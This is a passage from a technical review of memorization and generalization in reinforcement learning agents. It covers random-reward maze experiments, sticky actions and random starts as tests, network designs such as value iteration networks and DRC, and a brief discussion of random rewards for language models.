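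An agent learns what an object is worth only by walking into it, whereas a classifier receives the label of every image on every pass through the data. If the agent has learned from other levels to avoid bombs, it may seldom touch the bomb in a level where it is valuable, and so get little evidence that it should. A low training return can therefore result from poor exploration as well as limited capacity. The agent's data also change with its policy, while a classifier trains on the same images throughout.

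A level has many states, whereas an image has only one label. If BASIC has 49 free cells, there are 49 × 16 = 784 combinations of the agent's position and the objects still in place, not counting the key. The agent has to act in line with the level's signs in every state it reaches. If it has learned to navigate, it doesn't have to memorize an action for each state, because it can work out where to go from the signs and the positions of the objects.

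Different policies can also earn the same return. A classifier gets an image right only if it gives the assigned label, but an agent can collect the objects in any order and make detours without lowering its return. It is therefore harder to tell how many signs an agent has memorized from its average return than to tell how many labels a classifier has fitted from its training accuracy.

Finally, giving rewards random signs leaves much of the task intact. The walls, the agent's movements and the need to reach the key before time runs out are the same in every level, so an agent can learn to deal with them even if the rewards are random. Networks trained on random labels can also learn something of general use, since Arpit and colleagues found evidence of shared patterns in the networks' first-layer filters. But these networks have no skill comparable to navigation that would affect their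 test accuracy.

### From capacity to behaviour

Agents that can memorize random rewards do not necessarily memorize when the rewards are ordinary. The runs with 1,000 levels show this most clearly. With random rewards, ConvNet agents averaged 2.0 on the training levels and −0.1 on the test levels. With ordinary rewards, they averaged 2.1 on the training levels and 2.0 on the test levels. The same kinds of network could therefore store most of the signs in 1,000 levels, but still learned an almost fully general policy when the rewards allowed one.

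The test shows that the networks were large enough to memorize 1,000 levels, so limited capacity cannot explain why the agents trained on 1,000 ordinary levels generalized. The test is less conclusive for 10,000 levels, where the agents fitted only part of the random rewards.

The evidence that agents memorize ordinary mazes comes instead from the poor test returns of the ten-level agents. Those agents probably stored routes, since the rewards never varied. By contrast, the agent that collected the bomb and the thunderbolt had memorized the rewards and could navigate from an unfamiliar starting point.

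A more direct test would compare how agents learn in the two cases, as Arpit and colleagues did for classifiers. If the time needed to master ordinary levels grew slowly with their number, while the time for random rewards grew quickly, this would suggest that the agents were using what the ordinary levels have in common. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that have memorized the same random labels and finds that they agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. One could similarly train several agents on the same mazes and compare their actions in new mazes, although the agents might differ simply because several routes are equally good.

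### Random rewards in language models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, and gave each of its answers a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of test problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. The researchers tossed the coin again for every response, so the same answer to the same question could earn 1 once and 0 the next time. In the mazes the seed fixed each level's rewards, but here there were no fixed rewards to memorize. The improvement must have drawn on what the model had learned before, and researchers disagree about how. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on each update that can strengthen a model's existing habits, such as writing out computer code without running it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues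 (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and random rewards gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Other models, such as Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse in the original experiment. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with coin-toss rewards, even though its training questions were random strings of text following an instruction to solve a maths problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the competing explanations, considers the question open.

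## Why added randomness neither prevented nor revealed memorization

Researchers who trained and scored agents on the same Atari games already added randomness to the games to guard against memorization. An agent that had learned only a fixed sequence of moves would then score lower. Zhang and colleagues added randomness to their mazes during training, to see whether it would stop agents from memorizing, and after training, to see whether it would reveal the agents that had.

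### Replaying a fixed sequence

The Atari 2600 console had no built-in source of randomness. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) describe how programmers worked around this by computing a new pseudorandom number at every frame, even on the title screen, so that a person's delay before starting made each game a little different. A program that always starts on the same frame removes this variation.

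An algorithm called Brute takes full advantage of the fact that the same actions always have the same result. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the screens and rewards that followed. One attempt shows exactly what a sequence earns. Brute follows the best sequence found so far, without having to interpret the screen, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

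Machado and colleagues, some of whom designed Brute, report that it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. They also compared it with DQN, a neural network that estimates the return to expect from each possible action. They ran both algorithms on five games for 50 million frames, once in the ordinary deterministic version and once in a version that repeated the previous action 25% of the time:

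| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, 25% repeats | DQN, deterministic | DQN, 25% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute beat DQN in only two of the five deterministic games, but this comparison used a different scoring method from the 55-game comparison. When actions were randomly repeated, Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's hardly changed.

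A repeated action makes a difference only when the next action in the sequence differs from the last one. A sequence with eight such changes runs as planned with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. With 40 changes, the probability is about one in 100,000. Brute can therefore almost never replay a long sequence successfully.

Hausknecht and Stone tested several kinds of randomness on two sets of neural networks produced by simulated evolution. One set evolved in deterministic games and was known to memorize action sequences. The other evolved with a random action in 0.5% of frames. They argued that the ideal kind of randomness would lower the first set's scores without affecting the second's. Waiting for a random number of frames at the start of the game, up to 499, disrupted the memorizing networks but also harmed the others considerably. Random actions throughout the game drastically lowered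 the memorizing networks' scores, even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the previous action worked just as well and had very little effect on the second set.

These experiments measured how well an agent copes with small disturbances in a game it has trained on. That is a good measure of memorization for Brute. But a neural network chooses its action from the current state, so it can respond to a disturbance even if what it has learned applies to only a few levels.

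### Three kinds of randomness

The maze study examined stochastic policies, random starts and sticky actions.

A stochastic policy draws each action from a probability distribution. A3C agents always have one, and the entropy bonus keeps the distribution from narrowing too far. The entropy of the policy in state s is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the available actions. With the five actions in the mazes, H is about 1.61 if all are equally likely, about 0.46 if one has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, and 0 if one action is certain. Training adds a small multiple of H to the quantity it maximizes.

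With random starts, the agent begins each episode in a random cell, while the walls, objects and rewards stay the same for a given level. In Atari games, researchers cannot simply place the agent wherever they like, so they have instead begun the game with a random number of do-nothing actions or continued from a point in a recorded human game. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that the usual limit of 30 do-nothing actions leaves only 30 possible starting states, so memorization is harder but still possible. Machado and colleagues note that methods like Brute still do well with random starts. The game remains deterministic after the first state, so the algorithm only has to find a good sequence of actions for each start.

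Sticky actions disturb the whole episode. In the form that Zhang and colleagues call the default, the agent chooses action aₜ at step t, and the environment executes

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

where ζ is the stickiness. The alternative form repeats the action that the environment last executed, which may not be the one the agent last chose:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

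If an agent has been moving up and now chooses "right", the default form delays the turn by at most one step, because by the second step both the current and the previous choice are "right". In the alternative form, the environment can keep repeating "up". The delay is k steps with probability ζᵏ(1 − ζ). The average delay is ζ/(1 − ζ), which is a third of a step at a stickiness of 25% and 99 steps at 99%.

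Zhang and colleagues took the default form from the formula that Machado and colleagues had published. But Machado and colleagues also describe the delay as having no upper limit, which is true only of the alternative form. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current documentation for the Atari platform, also describes the alternative form. At the usual stickiness of 25%, the choice of form matters little, since two repeats in a row happen only one time in 16. According to the same documentation, 25% was the highest value at which human players noticed no delay.

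### Randomness during training

Every agent in the basic and random-reward experiments had a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus, but this much randomness did not stop some of them from memorizing their training levels. The bonus may still have reduced memorization, but Zhang and colleagues did not train agents without it for comparison or report how test returns varied with its strength.

They trained new agents with random starts, with sticky actions (25% stickiness), and with both, using the same range of training levels and the same reward flip probabilities as before. In BASIC, random starts improved test returns a little, but the agents still fitted even random rewards almost perfectly. Results with sticky actions, alone or combined with random starts, were very similar.

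The harder mazes gave slightly different results. In BLOCKS, the room with eight obstacles, combining random starts with sticky actions made it harder for agents to fit a large number of random-reward levels. In TUNNEL, the maze with corridors, the combination did not significantly change training returns. Test returns improved, but agents still did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. Zhang and colleagues published these results as bar charts without exact scores and do not explain why BLOCKS and TUNNEL differed.

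It is not surprising that agents could still fit random rewards. An agent can recognize a level by the positions of its objects, which stay the same when the agent starts in a different cell or repeats an action. With the added randomness, the agent must reach the right objects from more places, but it can use this skill in every level.

With ordinary rewards, random starts make the agent's experience more varied, but only by changing where it begins. If BASIC has 49 free cells and five of them hold objects, ten levels with random starts offer 440 starting states instead of ten, but still only ten arrangements of the objects.

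Later work helps explain why the extra starts helped at all on new levels. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) used a tiny cross-shaped gridworld in which the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels had its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that takes the shortest route in each level sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can solve all four levels by learning which way to go for each colour. The baseline agent learned the training levels perfectly but failed on new background colours. If the agent also experiences the other arms in each level, the colour no longer predicts the move, and the agent has to use its own position. Agents with this wider experience generalized to new colours.

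Weltevrede and colleagues then tried the idea in Four Rooms, a gridworld with 200 training levels that differ in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent's start. At the start of each training episode, a separate policy explored for a random number of steps. The agent took over wherever this policy stopped and learned only from what happened after that. This has the same effect as random starting positions, but it also works in environments where the experimenter cannot choose where the agent starts. It improved performance on new levels for two training methods, even though the agents learned from fewer steps.

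How the agent gets its extra experience also seems to matter. When the researchers only added random moves to a DQN agent's training data, its performance on new levels improved only slightly, and its estimates of future return became less accurate. An agent that starts in an unusual place and then plays as well as it can until the episode ends gets better information about the return to expect from that place. The maze agents with random starts also had this advantage, so the improvement in BASIC was probably small because random starts could add little to a fixed set of layouts.

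### Larger benefits in other environments

Added randomness helped more when Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In some runs, the environment replaced a fraction of the agent's actions with random ones. In others, the agent had a larger entropy bonus. Both changes improved performance on new levels by about the same amount, and each helped more than any of the standard supervised-learning methods they tried, such as dropout and penalties on large weights.

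This result does not contradict the maze study, because added randomness can improve an agent's performance on new levels and still leave it much worse there than on its training levels, as happened in TUNNEL. The type of randomness also differed. A random action can send the agent in any direction, while a sticky action only repeats the agent's previous action. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle ends the episode, so an agent that sometimes acts at random benefits from learning to keep its distance. In the mazes, hitting a wall reduces the reward by only 0.01. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary substantially between environments, and they had little success combining it with the other remedies.

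Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, looked at how randomness affects the updates themselves. They compared the gradient computed on training levels with the one computed on test levels, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (g_train · g_test) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_test‖)

A cosine near 1 means that an update that helps on the training levels also helps on the test levels. Random actions and sticky actions both raised this cosine and improved test performance in an artificial environment where a fixed neural network determined what happened after each action and the seed determined only the initial state.

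In CoinRun, however, the effect of random actions depended heavily on batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. The best discount factor also depended on randomness. When Song and colleagues added noise to the state of the artificial environment, agents did better on new levels with a discount factor closer to 1, but without the noise they did better with a lower one. The maze study used only one level of stickiness during training, and its learning rate and entropy bonus varied from run to run. Its results show that 25% stickiness does not reliably prevent memorization, but better-tuned randomness might have helped more.

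### Randomness as a test

A researcher without separate test levels can still disturb a trained agent on its training levels and see whether its return drops. To test this method, Zhang and colleagues trained agents without random starts or sticky actions, then added these only during evaluation. They compared these returns with the agents' returns on new levels.

In BASIC, agents that did badly on new levels still earned high returns on their training levels under sticky actions, random starts, or both. This was true of agents trained on only ten levels and those trained on random rewards. A researcher who relied on the scores from these randomized tests would have concluded that the agents had learned to solve mazes in general.

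Zhang and colleagues also varied the stickiness over almost its whole range. The curves of return against stickiness were almost identical for all four sizes of training set, although the agents' return on new levels rose from −0.1 with ten training levels to 2.1 with 10,000. A useful test would have shown at least part of this difference.

In the default form, returns fell only slightly even at 99%. At that setting, the environment nearly always executes the action the agent chose one step earlier. This delay has little effect because the right direction in a maze is usually the same from one step to the next. If the delay carries the agent one cell too far, it can turn back.

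With the alternative form, returns became negative at high stickiness for every agent. The environment starts with "stay" as the previous action, and at 99% stickiness a new choice takes effect only once in 100 steps on average. A 200-step episode would therefore have two new choices on average, and about 13% of episodes (0.99²⁰⁰) would have none. No agent could solve a maze under these conditions, so failure is not evidence of what an agent has learned.

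Neural networks had already done well in similar tests on Atari games. DQN lost little from sticky actions in the comparison with Brute. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger agent, but that Rainbow stayed ahead. These results do not rule out memorization, because the maze results show that an agent can withstand sticky actions and still fail on a new level.

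Small mistakes do little harm in the mazes, because moving carries no penalty and an agent that needs about 30 steps to finish has 200 available. Machado and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Q\*bert, where one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid and lose the player a life. Sticky actions might separate good agents from bad ones more clearly in a game like that, but the test would still use familiar levels.

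### What three agents did when disturbed

Zhang and colleagues again picked levels as illustrations, and traced three agents on them step by step to find out how the agents withstood the disturbances. A single episode can go well or badly by chance, but the traces suggest how an agent can score highly without having learned to solve mazes.

The first agent, trained on ten TUNNEL levels, was the one that stayed near its starting corner on a new level until time ran out. On one of its training levels, it took both diamonds and the key in about 32 steps, for a return of 2.1. With 25% stickiness, the same level took it about 46 steps. When it tried to go right, the environment repeated its previous move and sent it up. It went back down and tried to go right again, but the environment repeated the "down", so it overshot and had to correct again. It still collected everything and lost only 0.03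 to collisions, for a return of 2.07. With 99% stickiness in the default form, it again earned 2.07, in about 44 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then started this agent in a distant part of the same level. It stayed in the bottom right corner for the whole episode and collected no objects. Its total reward just before the end was −1.34, so it had spent 134 of its 200 steps trying to walk into something solid. The penalty for running out of time lowered its return to −2.34.

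Zhang and colleagues describe what this agent had learned as a "soft" lookup table. An ordinary lookup table gives an action only for the states it lists, while a soft one also works for states close to those the agent has learned. The agent can therefore return to its route after a small deviation, but its actions may be useless far from the route.

Sticky actions are probably a weak test because the agent's policy already includes some randomness during training, to encourage exploration. Suppose the agent takes its preferred action 90% of the time. Over a route of 24 steps, the chance that it takes a different action at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Almost every training episode therefore contains small deviations, and the agent practices recovering from them. Sticky actions then put it in states it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not check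 it, for instance by counting how often the disturbed agent entered a state it had not seen before.

The second agent had trained on 10,000 TUNNEL levels. From the distant start where the first agent had failed, it went directly to a diamond and then took the key, for a return of 1.1. It left the other diamond behind, although moving carried no penalty and it had plenty of time. From a start in the lower left corner, it collected everything and earned 2.1. It could find its way around the maze from unfamiliar places, though it did not always make the best choice of objects.

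With 25% stickiness, however, a repeated action pushed this agent into the bomb, and it scored 1.09. The agent that had memorized ten levels scored 2.07, so these two episodes made it look better than the agent that could solve mazes in general. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to happen to all agents about equally often, so comparisons between averages should remain fair. But the accidents lower the scores of both good and bad agents by an amount that is hard to estimate.

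The third agent was trained on 1,000 random-reward levels. From a random start, it collected a valuable bomb and thunderbolt. With sticky actions on the same level, it accidentally stepped on a diamond and lost 1 point, but otherwise did everything right. Random starts and sticky actions gave this agent little trouble because it could navigate, and neither changes which objects in a level are valuable.

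In all three cases, as in the training results, a disturbed agent may be in the wrong cell, but it is still in a training level, with the same walls and the same arrangement of objects. Each BASIC level has about 784 states, so ten levels have about 7,840. Neither sticky actions nor a different starting cell can take the agent outside this set, and every state of a new level lies outside it unless the level happens to match a training level. Weltevrede and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, calling a state reachable if some policy could encounter it in the training levels. They point out that generalizing to unreachable states is a different problem.

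### Distant starts in rooms and corridors

The averages in BASIC and the episode in TUNNEL seem to conflict on whether random starts reveal memorization. In BASIC, agents with poor returns on new levels kept high returns when they started in random cells. In TUNNEL, a random start immediately revealed memorization by the agent trained on ten levels.

Part of the explanation is that a random start can take an agent farther from what it knows in TUNNEL than in the open room. The open room has seven by seven cells with no walls between them, and no two cells are more than 12 steps apart. An agent that wanders early in training will probably visit most of the room in each of its ten levels. TUNNEL has up to 121 cells inside its outer wall, divided into corridors. Once the agent has settled on a route, it may rarely enter some of these corridors, and the direction that works on one side of a wall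 can be wrong on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that random starts are a more demanding test than sticky actions in their mazes. This explanation fits their results, but they did not measure how returns depended on how far the agent started from its usual route.

The two results are also of different kinds, one an average over many episodes and the other a single episode that the researchers selected. A random start can expose an agent in some episodes without lowering its average very much. Suppose that an agent earns 2.1 from four starts out of five and −2.34 from the fifth. Its average is then

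0.8 × 2.1 − 0.2 × 2.34 ≈ 1.21

This is well above what the ten-level agents earned on new levels, even in the easiest maze. An agent that could solve every maze but usually missed one diamond would earn about the same. In a comparison that included TUNNEL, Zhang and colleagues report that returns on disturbed training levels were very different from returns on new levels whenever the training set was small or the rewards were random.

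Random starts can therefore reveal a problem with an agent that has memorized a route, at least in a maze with enough walls, but they do not show how the agent would perform on a new level. They do not reveal a problem with an agent that navigates well but has memorized the rewards.

### Testing on held-out levels

Which disturbance works better depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues preferred random starts in their mazes, where they could place the agent in any free cell and where sticky actions caused accidents. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions for Atari games, partly because suitable starting states are hard to provide there. Sticky actions are still the recommended practice on that platform. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Environments* lists a 25% chance of a repeated action as the setting for the current versions of the games, and describes it as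 a way to stop agents from simply memorizing a sequence of actions. Brute's scores are good evidence that sticky actions work for that narrower purpose.

Zhang and colleagues recommended testing whether an agent can handle new levels by using levels drawn from the same source as the training levels but kept out of training. They considered this a more direct evaluation than adding randomness to the training levels. They advised it even for already noisy environments, because an agent can face different random disturbances in every episode while still playing the same ten mazes.

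## How network architecture changes what is memorized

The design of the network can change how much an agent memorizes. Many different policies earn a perfect return on the same ten training mazes, so the mazes alone do not determine which one the agent learns. This depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues studied the network's contribution to this bias by training agents with fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (ConvNets) on the same mazes.

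### Shared filters and separate weights

In an ordinary maze, a red diamond is worth +1 wherever it appears. This suits the shared filters of a ConvNet, because what they learn about a diamond in one cell holds in every cell.

An MLP has no such advantage because it has separate weights for each cell. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is always zero never changes. If BASIC, the empty room, has 49 free cells, ten training levels put the key in at most ten of them, and at least 39 never hold it. Assuming that the picture shows an absent object as zero, the weights for a key in those cells keep their random starting values, so the network responds arbitrarily when a test level puts the key there. Even with 100 random levels, about six cells would never have held the key.

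Randomly reversing the rewards makes a diamond's value depend on the level. What the network learns about a diamond in one level then doesn't predict its value in the next, so shared filters lose their advantage.

### More capacity and a smaller gap

The MLPs had two or three hidden layers with up to 1,024 units each, and were larger than the standard ConvNets. If the picture has seven channels of nine by nine cells, the smallest MLP had about 356,000 weights before its output layer, and the largest standard ConvNet had about 88,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried larger ConvNets, with up to seven layers of 512 filters, or about 7.6 million weights.

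The table compares the three groups on BASIC. The random rewards have a flip probability of 0.5, and each return is an average over the three runs with the highest training returns.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, test: MLP | Ordinary rewards, test: ConvNet | Ordinary rewards, test: larger ConvNet | Random rewards, training: MLP | Random rewards, training: ConvNet | Random rewards, training: larger ConvNet |
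|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With ordinary rewards, all three groups earned the maximum of 2.1 on their training levels, regardless of the number of levels. But with 1,000 training levels, the generalization gap was 0.5 for the MLPs and 0.1 for both groups of ConvNets.

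The generalization gap does not depend only on how much a network can memorize. The MLPs stored slightly more of the random rewards than the standard ConvNets at 10,000 levels (1.3 against 1.2) and did worse on new ordinary levels. But the larger ConvNets fitted the random rewards best, with a return of 1.6, and still had a smaller gap on ordinary levels than the MLPs at every training set size.

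The results with a flip probability of 0.2 support the same conclusion. At 10,000 levels, the larger ConvNets averaged 1.8 on the training levels and 1.7 on the test levels, compared with 1.7 and 1.4 for the MLPs. The ConvNets fitted more of the exceptions and followed the general rule better.

These are averages of three selected runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The pool of larger ConvNets also included the two smallest standard designs, and some of the selected runs may have used those. One exception to the general pattern came with a flip probability of 0.4 and 10,000 levels, where the MLPs averaged 0.8 on new levels, ahead of the standard ConvNets at 0.5 and the larger ones at 0.6. Still, the MLPs did worst on new ordinary levels in all four rows of the table, which is hard to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that generalization depends on how well the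 network's bias matches the problem's regularities, but they considered how to define this match formally an open problem.

Even with shared filters, none of the agents trained on ten levels generalized well. A filter can detect a key in any cell, but the agent must also work out which way to move, which depends on its own position. With 49 free cells, there are 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways to place the agent and the key, and ten levels contain at most 480 of them. Other researchers have therefore designed networks with some of the route-finding built in.

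### Value iteration inside a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a classic planning method into a ConvNet. Value iteration calculates how much each state is worth by repeating one update:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here Vₙ(s) is the value of state s after n updates, R(s, a) the reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor.

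Suppose a corridor has four cells, with the goal at the right end, a reward of 1 for entering it, and γ = 0.9. All values start at 0. The first update gives the cell next to the goal a value of 1, the second gives the cell to its left 0.9, and the third gives the far cell 0.81. An agent can now reach the goal by always choosing the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the cell it leads to. Next to the goal, this sum is 1 for entering the goal and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for turning back. If the goal moves to the left end, the same calculation produces values that increase toward the left.

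In a gridworld, an agent can reach only neighbouring cells in one step, so a convolutional layer can compute a step of value iteration. A value iteration network (VIN) first uses a small ConvNet to turn the picture of the maze into a map of rewards. The planning layer then combines the rewards and current values around each cell, once for every action, and keeps the highest result as the cell's new value. The network repeats this step with the same weights, 10 times for 8 by 8 maps and 20 times for 16 by 16, so that information about the goal can reach distant cells. Finally, it converts the action values for the agent's cell into probabilities.

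The network learns what the rewards are and how moves work by adjusting its weights, as any other network does. The design only ensures that what it learns passes through the same local calculation in every cell and at every repetition.

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs and ordinary ConvNets by reinforcement learning on the same random maps, then tested them on a separate set from the same generator. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. Over 1,000 test episodes, the share that reached the goal was:

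| Map size | VIN | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.5% | 33.1% |

On the larger maps, the ConvNet had twice as many training iterations as the VIN. The paper does not report the number of training maps or the training scores for this test. Its main experiment, in which the networks learned by imitating shortest paths, used 5,000 training maps. The ConvNet may have memorized the larger maps, or it may never have learned to solve them. The remark that it was "struggling" makes the second explanation plausible.

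In another of their experiments, a particle had to steer around obstacles to a goal, with 200 random layouts for training and 40 for testing. The VIN's average final distance from the goal was 0.30 in training and 0.35 in testing, while the ConvNet's rose from 0.39 to 0.59. The VIN started with an advantage, because its planning weights described moves on a grid before training began.

Tamar and colleagues also isolated the effect of reusing the same weights by giving each repetition of the planning step its own, which kept the network equally deep but gave it more weights to learn. In the imitation experiment on 16-by-16 maps, success on new maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Reusing weights helped more when data were scarce, as one would expect if it made up for missing examples.

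### Walls as penalties or barriers

The network in *Value Iteration Networks* (a VIN) assumes that moves work the same way in every cell, so it has to discourage routes through walls with negative rewards. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) explains why such a solution can work on the training maps but fail on larger ones.

Suppose that each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and the network has learned a penalty of 0.3 for passing through a wall. If the way around takes ten extra steps, it adds a penalty of 0.1, and the calculated values correctly lead around the wall. On a larger map, a detour of 40 extra steps would add 0.4, so the values would lead straight into the wall. Training on small maps does not favor learning a real barrier over learning a large enough penalty.

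Nardelli and colleagues proposed two designs. VProp lets the network learn a number p for each cell that controls how much value can pass through it, but a wall can still take the form of a penalty. MVProp removes this option by allowing only positive rewards to spread. Its update is

v(c) ← max( v(c), max over neighbours c′ of [ r(c) + p(c) · (v(c′) − r(c)) ] )

where v(c) is the value of cell c and r(c) its reward. When p is close to 1, the cell takes on most of its neighbour's value. When p is 0, it keeps only its own reward, and nothing passes through.

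They trained all three designs by reinforcement learning, five times each, and report these average success rates:

| Test maps | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, from the VIN study | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64 × 64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

The VIN scored 63.6%, well below the 82.5% in the original study. Its results varied considerably between runs, and Nardelli and colleagues consider the original figure consistent with their best result.

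The training maps came from a random generator, and the researchers mention no fixed pool, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many mazes a network memorizes from a small training set. It does show that solutions that fit the same training maps can perform very differently on larger ones, and that a network's inductive bias affects which solution it learns. MVProp succeeded because its design ruled out the solution that fails on large maps.

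### Recurrent networks in Sokoban

Networks with a built-in planning method work only where that method's assumptions hold. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a more general network could learn to plan without one. The main test was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes. A wrong push can make a board impossible to solve.

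The DRC network consists of convolutional modules with a memory. The memory has the same layout as the board, and shared filters update it. DRC(3,3) stacks three modules and runs the stack three times before each move, while the smaller DRC(1,1) runs a single module once. Neither version contains a value-iteration step.

The researchers trained both versions on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and tested them on new levels. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) solved a share of test levels 6.5 percentage points lower than its share of training levels, while the drop for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) also generalized better with the other two training sets. It had only about 17% more weights than DRC(1,1) but did about three times as much computation per move, so the extra computation may matter more than the extra weights.

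Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more, whereas the maze agents mastered small training sets easily. Guez and colleagues attribute the lower share to exploration. An agent can only memorize a solution it has already found, and solutions to hard levels are easier to find in a large set, where levels range gradually from easy to hard. When the researchers instead trained both versions to copy an expert's moves, the training errors on small data sets were similar, but DRC(3,3) did better on new levels. They say this supports the view that generalization depends on the architecture and the nature of the data, not just on capacity and the amount of data.

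They also compared DRC with other designs. After a billion steps of training, the networks solved these shares of the test levels:

| Network | Weights | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 99% |
| ResNet (a very deep ConvNet) | 52.6 million | 96% |
| ConvNet | 2.1 million | 92% |
| LSTM (memory without a spatial layout) | 2.2 million | 74% |
| VIN | 0.06 million | 56% |

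DRC(3,3), the ConvNet and the LSTM were almost the same size but failed on 1%, 8% and 26% of the levels respectively, so the number of weights does not explain these differences. The table has no training scores, though, so it can't be used to distinguish memorization from a general failure to learn.

The VIN did far better on a simpler task, finding a route through a random 32-by-32 gridworld. After a million steps it solved 80% of episodes, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for the ConvNet. After ten million, DRC(3,3) solved 99%, the VIN 97% and the ConvNet 90%. The VIN used only about 20,000 weights, while the others used several million. Its assumptions fit a map that stays the same while the agent moves. In Sokoban every push changes the map, which probably explains much of the VIN's poor score there, although its small size may also have lowered the score.

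Other tests suggest that DRC learned a procedure that carries over to new boards. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5 percentage points, and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. Making the agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move gave the network more time to compute and raised its success on harder levels by about 5 points. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated this test on a very similar agent throughout training. The benefit of waiting appeared within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a DRC agent trained on four boxes and found examples of internal plans that correctly connected boxes to targets on boards with five or six boxes.

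### Mazes with moving doors

More recently, Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, used reinforcement learning alone to train a small recurrent network on mazes, adapting a model that had previously learned from correct answers. The network has about 540,000 weights and updates its internal state several times before each move. In every episode, the agent faced a newly generated maze with ten randomly placed walls and five doors. Each door could open or close at any step, so the agent could not rely on a route it had worked out at the start.

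After enough training, the agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and its average path was close to the shortest possible. The experiment compared a network that kept its internal state from one move to the next with one that reset it before each move. Four of the five runs that kept the state learned faster, and the state settled more quickly after each move, which suggests that the network was reusing part of an earlier plan.

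This result extends the Sokoban finding to mazes that change during an episode, again using a network with no built-in value-iteration step. It does not show whether recurrence affects memorization, because the agent trained on a constant supply of new mazes and Dang and Rawlinson did not compare it with a network without recurrence. A direct test would be to train both kinds of network on the same ten or 100 mazes and compare their generalization gaps.

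### Rewards that belong to one level

No architecture can supply information missing from the input. When Zhang and colleagues reversed rewards with a probability of 0.5, neither the MLPs nor the larger ConvNets did much better on new levels than the standard ConvNets. With 10,000 training levels, the MLPs averaged −0.1 and the larger ConvNets averaged 0.1.

None of the planning studies used random rewards, but the design of a VIN suggests how it would handle them. The network would still have to classify each diamond as good or bad before planning a route. In a new level it would have no basis for doing so, and might plan an efficient route to a harmful object. It might also memorize fewer of the training rewards, because the part that produced the reward map in the main gridworld experiment used only the five-by-five area around each cell, which may be too small to identify a level. The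 gap between training and test returns would then be smaller because the training return was lower, without any improvement on new levels.

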